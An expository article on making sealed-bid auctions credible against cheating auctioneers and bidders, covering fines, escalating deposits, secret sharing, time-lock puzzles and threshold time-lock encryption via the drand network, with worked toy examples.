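An auctioneer can raise the price by revealing bids selectively. It commits to shill bids at many levels, waits for honest bidders to reveal theirs, and then reveals only the shill bids below the highest honest bid.

The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li gave the standard account of how an auctioneer can cheat without being detected in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020). They call a departure from the rules safe if no single bidder would notice it, because everything that bidder sees could have come from an honest auction with different rivals. In a second-price auction, for example, the auctioneer can safely charge 9 to a bidder who bid 10, but not 11. An auction is credible if no safe departure raises the auctioneer's expected revenue.

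Akbarpour and Li show that an auction designed to maximise revenue can't be truthful, credible and limited to one round at the same time. All three formats they compare use a reserve price, a minimum below which the auctioneer doesn't sell.

- The second-price auction is truthful and takes one round, but it isn't credible.
- The first-price auction takes one round and is credible, because the winner knows exactly what it should pay. It isn't truthful.
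- The ascending auction is truthful and credible. An auctioneer who invents a rival to push the price up risks driving out the last real bidder and selling nothing. But no fixed limit on the number of rounds holds for all value distributions.

A credible auction protects bidders only if the auctioneer is deterred by the risk that an individual bidder will detect cheating, and whether an auction is credible depends on what the auctioneer knows. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that if the seller has private information, the ascending auction is the only one of these formats that remains both credible and optimal.

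### Ferreira and Weinberg's auction with fines

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the trilemma by adding commitments and fines to a second-price auction. When all values come from the same distribution, their auction works as follows.

1. The bidders commit and then open as in the hash protocol, with the auctioneer forwarding every message.
2. The highest opened bid above the reserve price wins. Its owner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is larger.
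3. The owner of each unopened commitment pays a fine to the winner.
4. The auctioneer wins ties.

Paying the fines to the winner keeps the money away from the auctioneer. The winner can also count the unopened commitments, so it would notice a missing fine. A bidder using two names could collect its own fine, but under the second-price rule it gains nothing by hiding one of its bids.

Suppose the reserve price is 0 and the only real bid is 80. An honest auctioneer would earn nothing. A dishonest one commits to nine shill bids at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. After reading the real bid, it opens the shill bids from 10 to 70 and charges the bidder 70. It has to hide the 90, which would beat the real bid, and also the 80, because the auctioneer wins ties. With a fine f, it earns

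70 − 2f.

If it opened every bid, it would keep the item and earn nothing. Hiding the two bids is therefore profitable if the fine is below 35 and loses money only if the fine is above 35.

A fine of 36 wouldn't be safe in general. If the auctioneer had left out the 80, it would have to hide only one bid, and the fine would need to exceed 70. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* proves that hiding a shill bid is never profitable if the fine is at least as large as that bid, because the real winner pays less than the hidden bid. When no bidder's value can exceed a known maximum, a fine just above that maximum is enough.

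The auctioneer pays no fine for a shill bid that it opens, so a single shill bid of 70 would have raised the price to 70. But it would also have left the item unsold if the real bid had been 60, so it works like a reserve price of 70. An opened shill bid can't improve on a reserve price that already maximises expected revenue, which is why the proofs assume the auctioneer has set the best reserve price.

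For a single bidder whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best reserve price is 50, which sells the item half the time for an expected revenue of 25. An auctioneer who placed nine shill bids at 10, 20, and so on up to 90, and could hide them for free, would earn 45 on average, because it could charge the multiple of ten just below the real value. With a fine of 50 for each hidden bid, it earns 90 if the value is above 90, and 80 − 50 = 30 if the value is between 80 and 90. Below 80, the fines exceed the sale price, so the auctioneer opens every bid and sells nothing. Its average revenue falls to 12, less than half the 25 it would earn honestly.

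### Which value distributions allow a sufficient fine

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the reserve price is enough, whatever the number of bidders, if bidders' values follow a distribution with a monotone hazard rate. In such a distribution, among buyers willing to pay a given price, the share who drop out at the next small increase never shrinks as the price rises. Uniform and exponential distributions have this property, but distributions in which very high values are more common don't.

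In the worst case, no fine stops the auctioneer from profiting from shill bids. Suppose the chance that a single buyer's value is at least p is 1/p, for every p from 1 upwards. Any price of at least 1 then earns 1 on average. Let L be the fine for each unrevealed bid. The auctioneer commits to n shill bids at n²L, n⁴L, n⁶L and so on. The buyer's value reaches the lowest of them with probability 1/(n²L), and the fines total at most nL, so they cost at most 1/n on average. The buyer pays each shill amount often enough that it adds at least 1 − 1/n² to expected revenue, so the n amounts together bring in at least n − 1/n. With ten shill bids, the auctioneer earns an average of at least 9.8 after fines, compared with 1 for an honest sale. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the auctioneer can raise its shill bids to match.

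The α-strongly regular distributions lie between these cases. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly high values become rare. If the chance of a value above x falls as 1/x², for example, α is 1/2. When several bidders' values follow such a distribution, Ferreira and Weinberg can't rule out cheating entirely, but they can limit the gain from it to roughly any chosen percentage of revenue. For ten bidders, α = 1/2 and a limit of 1%, the fine they prove sufficient is 160,000 times the reserve price.

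In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni trace the remaining cheating to private channels. An auctioneer could tell Alice at 10:00 that the commit phase has ended, read her opening, and then enter a shill bid based on it in the auction it is still running with Bob. A shared message board prevents this, and they prove that the auction is then fully credible for every α above 0. For α below 1 and n bidders, it is enough for each bidder to deposit

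r × (n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α),

where r is the reserve price. With ten bidders and α = 1/2 this is 80 times the reserve price, which is far less than 160,000 times but still a lot of money for a small agent. The worst case remains out of reach even with a shared board.

*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) solves that case with deposits that grow during the auction. Each bidder first commits to a bid and deposits the reserve price. The auctioneer then calls out rising levels. Bidders whose bids are above the current level raise their deposits to the next one, and the others stop. When at most one bidder is left, every bidder reveals its bid, including those who stopped early. A bidder who refuses to reveal, or whose behaviour didn't match its bid, forfeits its deposit to the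 winner.

Suppose the reserve price is 10, the levels double each time, and a real bidder has committed to a bid of 50. The bidder raises its deposit to 20, 40 and 80, and then stops. A shill bid of 90 that is still active then also has a deposit of at least 80. To sell to the real bidder, the auctioneer would have to forfeit that deposit for a payment of at most 50. The auctioneer could lose less by dropping the shill bid earlier, but it would have to do so before knowing where the real bidder stops.

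This auction is credible for every distribution with a finite revenue-maximising price, provided the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. With levels suited to the distribution, it takes a constant number of rounds on average. Agents with low values also need less capital, since with doubling levels nobody deposits more than twice its bid. The deposits show roughly how much each bidder bid, but only after all the bids are fixed. A rival could still react by refusing to open its bid, but it would lose its deposit.

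### Opening a bid without its owner

Fines make refusal expensive, but they don't recover the missing bid. An adversary who cares more about the result than the money can pay the fine and keep its bid hidden. A different kind of remedy removes the bidder's choice over whether to reveal.

One method is for each bidder to split the opening into secret shares among the other bidders when committing. Suppose Alice bids 41 and wants any two of her three rivals to be able to recover her bid together. She picks a random number, 7, and gives the first rival 41 + 7 = 48, the second 41 + 14 = 55 and the third 41 + 21 = 62. If Alice refuses to open, the first two rivals can subtract 48 from 55 to get 7, then 7 from 48 to get 41. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders so that a single share reveals nothing, and Alice shares her nonce in the same way.

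Alice could cheat by handing out shares that don't fit together. Pedersen designed his commitments partly to prevent this. Alice publishes a commitment to 41 and another to 7, and each rival multiplies them together in the right proportions to get a commitment to its own share, which it can check against the share Alice sent. This relies on the same property that let Bob turn Alice's commitment into one for a higher bid.

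The number of shares needed to reconstruct a bid is usually a majority, so the auction is vulnerable to invented bidders. An adversary that enters under six names alongside five honest bidders holds six of the eleven sets of shares and can read every honest bid before the commit phase ends. This is worse than selective reveal because the bids are no longer secret. Alice also has to know who the other bidders are before she commits, so that she can send them shares. The method suits a fixed group of agents with verified owners better than an auction open to anyone.

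The alternative is a bid that opens without help from the bidder or its rivals. Anyone can force open a time-lock puzzle by computation, and a network of key holders can release a decryption key at a set time. Zhang and colleagues run an auction without deposits by having a blockchain's operators decrypt the bids automatically. Alpos and colleagues argue that an auction can't hide bids, prevent free withdrawal and cost losers nothing all at once, but their argument assumes that a bidder can refuse to open its bid, so it doesn't apply to bids that open without the bidder's help.

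| Remedy | What happens to an unopened bid | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | It doesn't count, and its owner loses money | The loss exceeds the gain from hiding, and the bidder cares about money |
| Opening shared among the bidders | The others reconstruct it | A majority of the names belong to honest bidders who stay online |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone can compute it | Nobody can finish the computation before bidding closes |
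| Key released by a network | Anyone can decrypt it | Too few key holders collude to open bids early, and enough of them respond on time |

A bidder may be unable to pay even after its bid is opened. Tyagi and colleagues point out that a bidder can watch the other bids open and move its money elsewhere before the auction settles, which cancels its bid as effectively as refusing to reveal it. They therefore combine forced opening with a proof that the bidder's locked funds cover its hidden bid. Zhang and colleagues instead delay every transaction on the blockchain by the same amount, so that nobody can move money in response to an opened bid before the auction settles.

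## Time-lock puzzles that open a bid by computation

A time-lock puzzle seals a bid so that anyone can recover it by doing a set number of computing steps in sequence, which takes minutes or hours depending on the machine. The bid stays secret while others bid and becomes public later, even if its owner refuses to open it.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, designed the puzzle that most later systems use, and listed sealed auction bids first among its applications. They first rejected a simpler design, in which a bidder encrypts its bid with a short key and discards the key, so that others must try every possible key to open the bid. A thousand machines would search a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky guess could end the search early.

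### The puzzle and its shortcut

In their design, Alice's agent picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get N. It also picks a number a and a number of steps t. The value that unlocks the bid is

a^(2^t) mod N,

the remainder when a^(2^t) is divided by N. To compute it, start with a, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by N, and repeat until you have squared t times. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so t squarings bring it to 2^t.

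With N = 253, a = 2 and t = 10, the successive remainders are

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

Alice can get to 71 another way, because she knows that 253 is 11 × 23. By Euler's theorem, the powers of a modulo N repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) steps when a shares no factor with N. Here that is 10 × 22 = 220 steps. She can therefore replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, she needs only 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁶, which leave remainders of 36 and 9 when divided by 253. Their product is 324, which leaves 71.

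The shortcut saves almost no work in the toy case, but the reduced exponent is never longer than N. With a 2,048-bit N, Alice needs about 2,048 squarings and at most as many multiplications, whether t is a million or a trillion, while everyone else has to do all t squarings.

To seal the bid, Alice encrypts it under a random key K with an ordinary cipher. She adds a^(2^t) to K and publishes the sum along with the encrypted bid, N, a and t. If K is 41 in the toy case, the sum is 41 + 71 = 112. She then erases the primes. Anyone who does the ten squarings gets 71, and can subtract it from 112 to recover K and decrypt the bid.

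Bob could use the shortcut too if he could factor N. Factoring 253 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit N on existing computers. Rivest and colleagues note that computing (p − 1)(q − 1) from N is as hard as factoring N.

The design also assumes that extra machines don't help. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so machines can't work on different squarings at the same time. Several processors can share the work inside a single squaring, but Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to gain much from this. In *Timed Commitments* (2000), Boneh and Naor reviewed the known parallel methods and found that they either gave small speed-ups or needed more processors than it would take to factor N. Nobody has proved the assumption. According to Tyagi and colleagues, finding a faster method has been proved to be as hard as factoring N, but only for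 attackers restricted to general-purpose arithmetic.

A time-lock puzzle takes a set amount of computation to solve, so when it opens depends on when someone starts. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for five years, it opens after fifteen. In an auction, an attacker will start as soon as it sees the sealed bid, while honest solvers may wait to find out whether they need to.

### Timed commitments

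A time-lock puzzle alone works badly in an auction because somebody has to do the long computation even when Alice is willing to open her bid, and nobody can tell before solving the puzzle whether it contains a bid. Boneh and Naor solve both problems with a timed commitment, which works in three phases.

1. Alice posts her sealed bid, with a proof that the squarings will recover it.
2. When bidding closes, she normally opens the bid herself by posting a short value that anyone can check quickly.
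3. If she doesn't, anyone can force the commitment open by squaring. The solver gets the bid and a proof that it is correct, so other readers don't have to repeat the work.

To convince readers who haven't done the squarings, Alice publishes the results after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to t squarings. In the toy case the first four are 4, 16, 9 and 31, which are 2 raised to the powers 2, 4, 16 and 256. Each exponent is the square of the one before it, and Alice gives a short zero-knowledge proof of this for each neighbouring pair. Thirty such proofs cover 2³⁰ squarings, or about a billion. Boneh and Naor estimate that checking takes at most about 1,000 exponentiations, even for 2⁵⁰ squarings.

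Forced opening removes the gain from selective reveal. The bidder who committed to 50 and 100 and hid the 100 paid only 50. With timed commitments, a solver opens the 100, and the bidder pays 100, the same as if it had opened both bids. Refusing to open a bid only delays the result, so the auction needs neither a large deposit nor an honest majority of bidders. A rival also can't remove Alice's bid by blocking her opening message.

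Tyagi and colleagues leave out the proof that Alice attaches when she commits. Instead, if a commitment turns out to contain nonsense, the solver proves that it does, and the auction ignores the commitment. A cheating bidder can't use this to withdraw after seeing the other bids, because it had to decide whether its bid was valid before seeing them, but it can waste the solver's time.

Forced opening also makes every losing bid public. Novakovic, Kavousi and colleagues object in *Cryptobazaar* that a bidder's rivals can use this information in the next auction. Their protocol reveals only the two highest bids, and a run with 128 bidders and 1,024 possible prices takes less than half a second. But it needs every bidder to take part in the computation, and it relies on some outside arrangement, such as fines, to punish those who misbehave.

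### How long the puzzle must last

The puzzle has to take longer than the commit phase to solve, even on the fastest machine an attacker might own. If a bid must stay secret for W seconds and the attacker can do s squarings a second, then t, the number of squarings the puzzle requires, must be greater than W × s. An honest solver needs t divided by its own speed, so it waits longer than W multiplied by the ratio of the attacker's speed to its own.

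Suppose the commit phase lasts ten minutes, an attacker can do 200 million squarings a second and an honest solver can do 20 million. To stay sealed for the whole phase, a bid posted at the start needs a puzzle of 600 × 200 million, or 120 billion, squarings. An honest solver needs 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, to open it. If the solver starts only when the commit phase ends, the auction takes at least 110 minutes.

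If the attacker is twice as fast as the seller assumed, it reads the first bid after five minutes and has five more to use it. Doubling t would prevent this, but honest solvers would then need 200 minutes. Bids posted later can use smaller puzzles. With two minutes left, 24 billion squarings are enough, and an honest solver finishes them in 20 minutes.

Tyagi and colleagues calculate t, the number of squarings in the puzzle, for an auction on Ethereum. They assume that all bidders can post at about the same time, so a bid has to stay secret only until the blockchain records it, which they estimate takes five minutes. They set t to 2³⁹, about 550 billion, to allow for an attacker that does 2³⁰ squarings a second. The time needed to solve the puzzle varies widely with the hardware.

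| Squarings per second | Hardware, for a 2,048-bit N | Time for 2³⁹ squarings |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ (17 million) | Programmable chips, demonstrated | 9.1 hours |
| 2²⁸ (270 million) | Purpose-built chips, projected | 34 minutes |
| 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) | Allowance for an attacker | 8.5 minutes |

Tyagi and colleagues expect a forced opening to take about eight hours, even with a purpose-built chip for the squarings. The solver also has to compute a proof that its answer is correct, which they assume it does on an ordinary processor. Keeping bids secret for five minutes can therefore delay honest bidders by a working day if somebody refuses to open.

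In 1996, Rivest and colleagues thought the difference in speed would be manageable, because consumers could buy hardware within a small constant factor of what intelligence agencies had. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 64.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. In 1999 Rivest published LCS35, a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take about 35 years, even if the solver kept moving to faster machines. It was solved in 2019. In a talk that year, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest credited the first solution to the programmer Bernard Fabrot and the second to a team led by Simon Peffers. Fabrot needed about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop computer. At the speed in the top row of the table, the puzzle would take 55 days.

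Choosing t is easier for an auction designer than it was for Rivest, because the designer can do it shortly before the auction and doesn't have to predict decades of hardware progress. The designer still has to guess how fast today's best hardware is, and an attacker with an unusually fast chip has no reason to disclose it.

A wrong guess gives the attacker a last look in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, it mainly helps a seller who wants to place a shill bid.

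### Opening many bids with one computation

If a hundred bidders refuse to open their bids, solvers must compute a hundred separate chains of squarings. They can run the chains on different machines at the same time, so the wait needn't grow, but the total computation does. An adversary could exploit this by posting a hundred low bids and opening none of them.

In 2019, Malavolta and Thyagarajan introduced homomorphic time-lock puzzles, which anyone can combine into one puzzle without opening them. All bidders use the same N, and none of them knows its factors. They can still make new puzzles because a setup procedure publishes a number g and the result h = g^(2^t) mod N.

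In the toy case, the published pair is 2 and 71. Alice picks a random exponent, say 3, and raises both numbers to that power modulo 253, which gives 8 and 169. She posts the 8 and uses the 169 to mask her bid. To get 169 from 8, Bob has to square ten times. Alice does not need the factors of 253, because cubing the start of the chain also cubes the end.

To seal a bid b with a random exponent r, a bidder posts two numbers:

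u = g^r mod N,
w = h^(rN) × (1 + N)^b mod N².

The first factor of w is the mask, and the second carries the bid. Once the mask is removed, the bid is easy to recover because (1 + N)^b leaves a remainder of 1 + bN when divided by N². For N = 253 and a bid of 41, the remainder is 10,374. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 253 gives 41.

Multiplying Alice's u by Bob's u, and her w by his, adds their random exponents and their bids. The result is a single puzzle that contains the sum of the two bids, and one chain of t squarings opens it.

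An auction needs the individual bids, so each bidder puts its bid in different digits of the sum. If Alice seals 41 and Bob seals 38 × 1,000, the sum is 38,041, which shows both bids. Cicada, a 2023 system by Glaeser and colleagues, packs bids this way. An N of 2,048 bits has room for 63 bids of 32 bits each, and the designer has to know the number of bidders before choosing N.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing*, remove that limit. They give bidder k the factor 1 + N^k instead of 1 + N, and do the arithmetic modulo N^(M+1) for up to M bidders. The solver still does one chain of t squarings, then extracts the bids one by one. They argue that their numbers are shorter than Cicada's, but their comparison assumes that N is barely larger than the highest bid, and N must also be too long to factor. With a 2,048-bit N and 100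 bidders, each number is about 207,000 bits long. Packing 100 bids of 32 bits each into one N would need numbers of about 6,400 bits.

The long numbers also slow down honest solvers more than attackers. To open the whole bundle, a solver must square modulo N^(M+1), but someone who wants only the first bidder's bid can square modulo N, which is much faster. The seller would have to set t for the faster calculation, so anyone opening the whole bundle would wait longer.

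Sharing one N also means that whoever generated it can open every bid immediately if they kept the factors. Abadi (2024), in *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles*, argues that relying on a trusted party to generate N defeats the purpose, since that party could simply hold the secret and release it on time. The scheme by Tyagi and colleagues also needs a trusted setup, although one N can serve any number of auctions and puzzle lengths. *Efficient CCA Timed Commitments in Class Groups* (2022) proposes avoiding this setup by using class groups, a kind of arithmetic in which even the person who sets up the system doesn't know the number that would give the shortcut.

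### What a bid costs and who pays the solver

Making a timed commitment takes little computation. In the system that Tyagi and colleagues built, a laptop-class processor prepared a bid in 71 milliseconds, compared with 66 milliseconds without the puzzle. A version that used general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs took more than 20 seconds. Posting a bid on Ethereum cost about $134 in fees when they measured it, and about 90% of that paid for checking the proof that the bidder's funds covered the bid. They expected the same bid to cost about $1.50 on a cheaper blockchain.

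Their system doesn't combine puzzles, so each abandoned bid needs its own chain of squarings. In an example from Li and colleagues, a machine that rents for $0.32 an hour and does 100 million squarings a second would open a puzzle of 10 trillion squarings in 28 hours, for about $8.90. A hundred separate puzzles of that size would cost $890, while a combined one would cost $8.90 plus the extra cost of working with longer numbers.

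Honest bidders and the seller want the auction to finish, but each would rather someone else did the computation to force open the hidden bids. Tyagi and colleagues make every bidder lock up a small reward with its bid, which goes to whoever forces the bid open. The reward only has to cover the cost of the computation, so it can be far smaller than a deposit meant to deter bidders from keeping their bids hidden. It can't be much larger than that cost, though, because solvers would then profit from blocking honest bidders' openings and collecting their rewards.

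A bidder could also pretend to abandon its bid, let others do most of the squaring, and then publish the answer and take back the reward. Each bidder therefore locks up a further sum, which it loses if it doesn't open its bid on time. Someone could also copy a solver's answer as soon as it appears and claim the reward first. To prevent this, the solver builds its name into the proof, where nobody can change it without redoing the work.

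Li and colleagues see problems with making either the winner or the seller pay for opening bids. Suppose the winner values the item at $100, the next bid is $98 and the winner must also pay $5 for the computation. The winner then pays $103 and loses $3 despite bidding truthfully. If the seller pays for each opening instead, a bidder can give a solver the answer and split the fee for computation that nobody did.

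Their solution is a contest in which solvers race to open the combined puzzle and the first correct answer wins a share of the sale price. The best share follows from a simple calculation if solvers' speed rises in proportion to the prize. Let P be the sale price and V the prize. The seller keeps P − V, and the number of auctions it can finish per day is proportional to V, so its daily revenue is proportional to

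(P − V) × V,

which is largest at V = P/2. The seller would give half the sale price to the solver. That makes sense only for a seller with a queue of auctions waiting. It also assumes that solvers can keep buying more speed with more money, while the puzzle is safe only if an attacker can't.

Solvers in the contest earn nothing if every bidder opens its own bid before a solver finishes, so they have little reason to start unless they expect a bidder to refuse. If no solver answers by the deadline, the auction counts only the bids that their owners opened, so bidders can again reveal selectively. Li and colleagues show that one honest solver is enough to prevent this, but they offer no protection if all the solvers agree to withhold. They also consider auctions where only solvers can open the bids and bidders' values may be zero. They prove that if the rules make honesty the best choice for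 every bidder and solver in all cases, and guarantee that nobody loses money, the seller can't earn anything.

### Puzzles that a rival can alter

The arithmetic that lets a solver combine puzzles also lets Bob change Alice's. If he multiplies her w by 1 + N, the bid inside goes up by one. He can disguise the copy with a random exponent, as he could with a Pedersen commitment. He couldn't open a copied commitment until Alice opened hers, but the solvers will open his copied puzzle and reveal his winning bid even if he stays silent.

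Li and colleagues prevent this by requiring each bidder to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the bid and the random exponent inside its puzzle. Bob can't produce one because he doesn't know Alice's bid. Tyagi and colleagues hash the end of the chain to get a key for a cipher that detects tampering, so if Bob alters the encrypted bid, it no longer decrypts. They combine this with a Pedersen commitment and a proof that the bidder knows its contents.

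Non-malleability can protect a puzzle only until it can be opened, which anyone can eventually do. Freitag and colleagues proved that even until then, full protection is impossible when the attacker can submit many bids. For example, Bob could cut the text of Alice's sealed puzzle into pieces and submit each piece as a bid. He doesn't know what she bid, but his bids together determine it. Freitag and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition, which only requires that short results computed from Bob's bids, such as the highest one, aren't related to Alice's bid. Tyagi and colleagues think this is enough for most natural auctions.

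### Puzzles without factoring

A puzzle built from a hash function would need no secret primes or trusted setup, but sealing a bid would take as long as opening it. If the bidder made its key by hashing a number a billion times in a row, it would have to compute every hash itself, because it has no shortcut.

In *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011), Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved a limit on puzzles that use the hash function as a black box, meaning that they only feed in inputs and read outputs. An attacker with enough machines can open such a puzzle in no more rounds of hashing than the number of hashes the maker computed. The maker can therefore save time only by spreading its work over several machines. It picks many random numbers, hashes them in parallel, and publishes the first number openly and each later one masked by the hash of the one before. A solver has to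 unmask them in order.

An agent with eight processors could make a ten-minute puzzle of this kind in 75 seconds if the attacker's processors were no faster than its own. If the attacker's were ten times as fast, the agent would need twelve and a half minutes. It could make the puzzle before the auction starts, since the puzzle hides only a key, but it would need a new one for every bid.

Puzzles that take little computation to make therefore need some extra mathematical structure. In the standard puzzle, a large quantum computer could defeat that structure by factoring N with Shor's algorithm and using Alice's shortcut. It could also find the equivalent shortcut in a class group. Abadi points to a puzzle by Agrawal and colleagues based on lattice problems, which researchers believe would resist quantum attack.

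Quantum computers threaten a short auction less than most encrypted data, because every bid becomes public within hours. But if many auctions share one N, an attacker who factors it once can read every bid in later auctions as soon as it appears. If every bidder generates its own N, the attacker has to factor a new one before each commit phase ends.

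## Encrypting bids to a future date with a network of key holders

The time a puzzle takes to open depends on hardware speeds that the auction designer has to guess. Time-lock encryption avoids this guess by using a network that publishes a decryption key at a set time. A bidder encrypts its bid to that time, and nobody can read the bid until then. Afterwards anyone can decrypt it, even if the bidder has disappeared.

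The idea is older than time-lock puzzles. Tim May proposed it on the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1993, with a trusted third party keeping the secrets, and Hewlett-Packard presented a "Time Vault Service" in 2002. Rabin and Thorpe designed a version with several key holders in 2006 and wrote that no solution was in common use.

*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses an existing network, the League of Entropy. This group of companies, universities and foundations operates a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh, checkable random value at fixed intervals. Its servers run software called drand. In each round they jointly sign the round number, and the signature is the random value. Because rounds follow a fixed timetable, nobody has the signature for a future round until it is published at a known time. *tlock* uses that signature as a decryption key.

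### Sealing a bid to a round

An auction with time-lock encryption works as follows.

1. The seller posts the auction number, the pricing rules, the network's public key, and the number of the round that will open the bids. With a round every three seconds, a round 200 ahead opens in ten minutes.
2. Alice's agent encrypts the text "Alice, 17, 41000" to that round and posts the result. It needs only the public key and the round number, and it doesn't contact the network.
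3. When the round arrives, the servers publish their signature on its number, as they would have done without an auction.
4. Every reader uses the signature to decrypt all the bids and applies the pricing rule.

Alice sends one message and doesn't have to keep a nonce for a reveal phase. As with a time-lock puzzle, her bid can be opened without her help, so the auction needs no deposit to deter bidders from revealing selectively.

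### The pairing equation

The network's secret key is a large number s. The scheme uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of the point. Anyone can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

Everyone knows a fixed starting point G. The network's public key is P = sG. For round number ρ, a hash function H turns ρ into a point H(ρ) in a second group of points, and the network's signature on the round is

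π = sH(ρ).

This is a BLS signature, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. It works as a decryption key because of a function e, called a pairing, which takes one point from each group and returns an element of a third group. For any numbers a and b and any point Q in the second group,

e(aG, bQ) = e(G, Q)^(ab).

A multiplier on either point therefore becomes an exponent on the result. To encrypt, Alice picks a random number r and publishes U = rG. Then

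e(P, H(ρ))^r = e(G, H(ρ))^(rs) = e(U, π).

Alice can compute the left-hand side today from the public key, the round number and her own r. Once the network publishes π, anyone can compute the right-hand side. Both sides give the same value, which Alice uses to mask her bid.

A toy version replaces the curve points with the numbers 0 to 10, added modulo 11, and takes G = 1 and e(a, b) = 2^(ab) mod 23. Suppose the secret key s is 3, so the public key P is also 3, and the round number hashes to 5. Alice picks r = 7 and publishes U = 7. She computes e(3, 5) = 2¹⁵ mod 23 = 16, then 16⁷ mod 23 = 18. When the round arrives, the network publishes π = 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Bob computes e(7, 4) = 2²⁸ mod 23, which is also 18. The toy version provides no secrecy because P equals s, whereas on a real curve P doesn't reveal s.

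Before the signature appears, Bob has P, H(ρ) and U, and would need to combine r and s without knowing either. Cryptographers assume this is infeasible (the bilinear Diffie-Hellman assumption), but nobody has proved it.

### Preventing changes to a sealed bid

If Alice only masked her bid with the shared value, Bob could alter it without reading it. The mask flips some bits of the message, and applying it again flips them back. If Bob flips the last bit of Alice's masked bid, her 41,000 opens as 41,001. Because he knows the message begins with her name, he can also flip the bits that turn "Alice" into his own name.

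The full scheme, which Boneh and Franklin designed in 2001, prevents this. Alice draws a random string σ and computes r by hashing σ together with her message M. She posts three items:

- U = rG,
- V, which is σ masked with a hash of e(P, H(ρ))^r,
- W, which is M masked with a hash of σ.

A reader with the round's signature computes e(U, π), uses it to recover σ from V, and uses σ to recover M from W. The reader then hashes σ and M to get r and checks that rG equals U. If Bob has changed W, the reader recovers a different M, gets a different r, and rejects the bid. Bob can't supply a matching U because he knows neither σ nor M.

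Another bidder can still repost Alice's whole encrypted message as his own, so bidders have to encrypt their name and the auction number along with the bid, just as they would include them in a hash commitment.

Gailly and colleagues plan a faster variant without the final check, because they argue that a message everyone will soon decrypt doesn't need such strong protection. An auction does need it, because an altered copy of a bid causes harm once it is decrypted. As a second safeguard, their released software time-locks only a short key and encrypts the message under that key with a cipher that detects tampering. Encrypting Alice's signature along with her bid would also work.

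Sealing and opening a bid takes little computation. On a desktop processor, the faster of two implementations encrypted 539 keys a second and decrypted 1,014, so a reader could open a hundred bids in about a tenth of a second. The slower one, written in TypeScript for web browsers, took about 38 milliseconds to encrypt a key.

### How the servers sign together

If one server held s, its operator could read every bid. The League's servers generated the key jointly, so each holds a share and none has ever held the whole key.

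The shares work like those in the earlier example, where the secret 41 became 48, 55 and 62, and any two of them recovered it. From the first two shares, 2 × 48 − 55 = 41. The servers never do this sum with the shares themselves. The first server publishes 48H(ρ) and the second publishes 55H(ρ). Anyone can then compute

2 × 48H(ρ) − 55H(ρ) = 41H(ρ),

which is the network's signature on round ρ. The shares stay secret, so the servers can sign the next round in the same way. Any sufficient set of servers produces the same signature. Each server also has its own public key, which lets readers check its part and discard a wrong one.

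A group like this is called a threshold network because it can produce a signature only if a set number of servers take part. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the League had 23 servers and a threshold of 13. drand requires the threshold to be more than half the number of servers.

The League's original network signed each round number together with the previous signature, so nobody knew what it would sign more than one round ahead. A newer mode signs the round number alone, which lets anyone encrypt to a future round. The League launched this mode on its main network in March 2023 (drand, 2023) and shortened the interval between rounds from 30 seconds to three.

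### What bidders have to trust

Any 13 of the 23 servers, working together, could read every bid before the auction closed. They could sign the round number early or recover the network's secret key s from their shares, and with s they could open anything sealed to the network. They wouldn't have to publish anything, so the message board would show no trace. An insider who had read the bids could then submit an ordinary bid before the deadline.

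drand's *Timelock Encryption* acknowledges this risk and argues that the number of independent members keeps it small. When the network called quicknet started, 18 organisations ran its 22 servers. The smallest majority is 12 servers. Since 18 organisations ran 22 servers, those with more than one had four extra between them, so eight organisations could have controlled 12. That is still a large conspiracy for most auctions. But the same key protects everything sealed to the network, so the reward for a conspiracy grows with the number and value of the auctions that use it.

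When new organisations join, the League hands out new shares of the same secret, because a new secret would make existing messages impossible to open. If 13 holders kept their old shares instead of deleting them, they could combine them to recover the secret, even if most had left the League.

If 11 of the 23 servers stop, the remaining 12 can't sign and no bid opens. Raising the threshold to 18 would make it harder to read bids early, but six stopped servers could then block opening. With n servers and a threshold of t, it takes t servers to open bids early and n − t + 1 to prevent them from opening.

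A temporary outage only delays the result if the seller waits. If the seller instead cancels the auction and starts another with the same bidders, the network may recover during the new commit phase and publish the missing signature. Everyone could then read the old bids while still choosing new ones.

A permanent shutdown is worse because, according to drand, League members would delete their keys, and messages sealed to later rounds would stay closed until a quantum computer could break the encryption. Such a computer could derive the secret key s from the public key and open every round.

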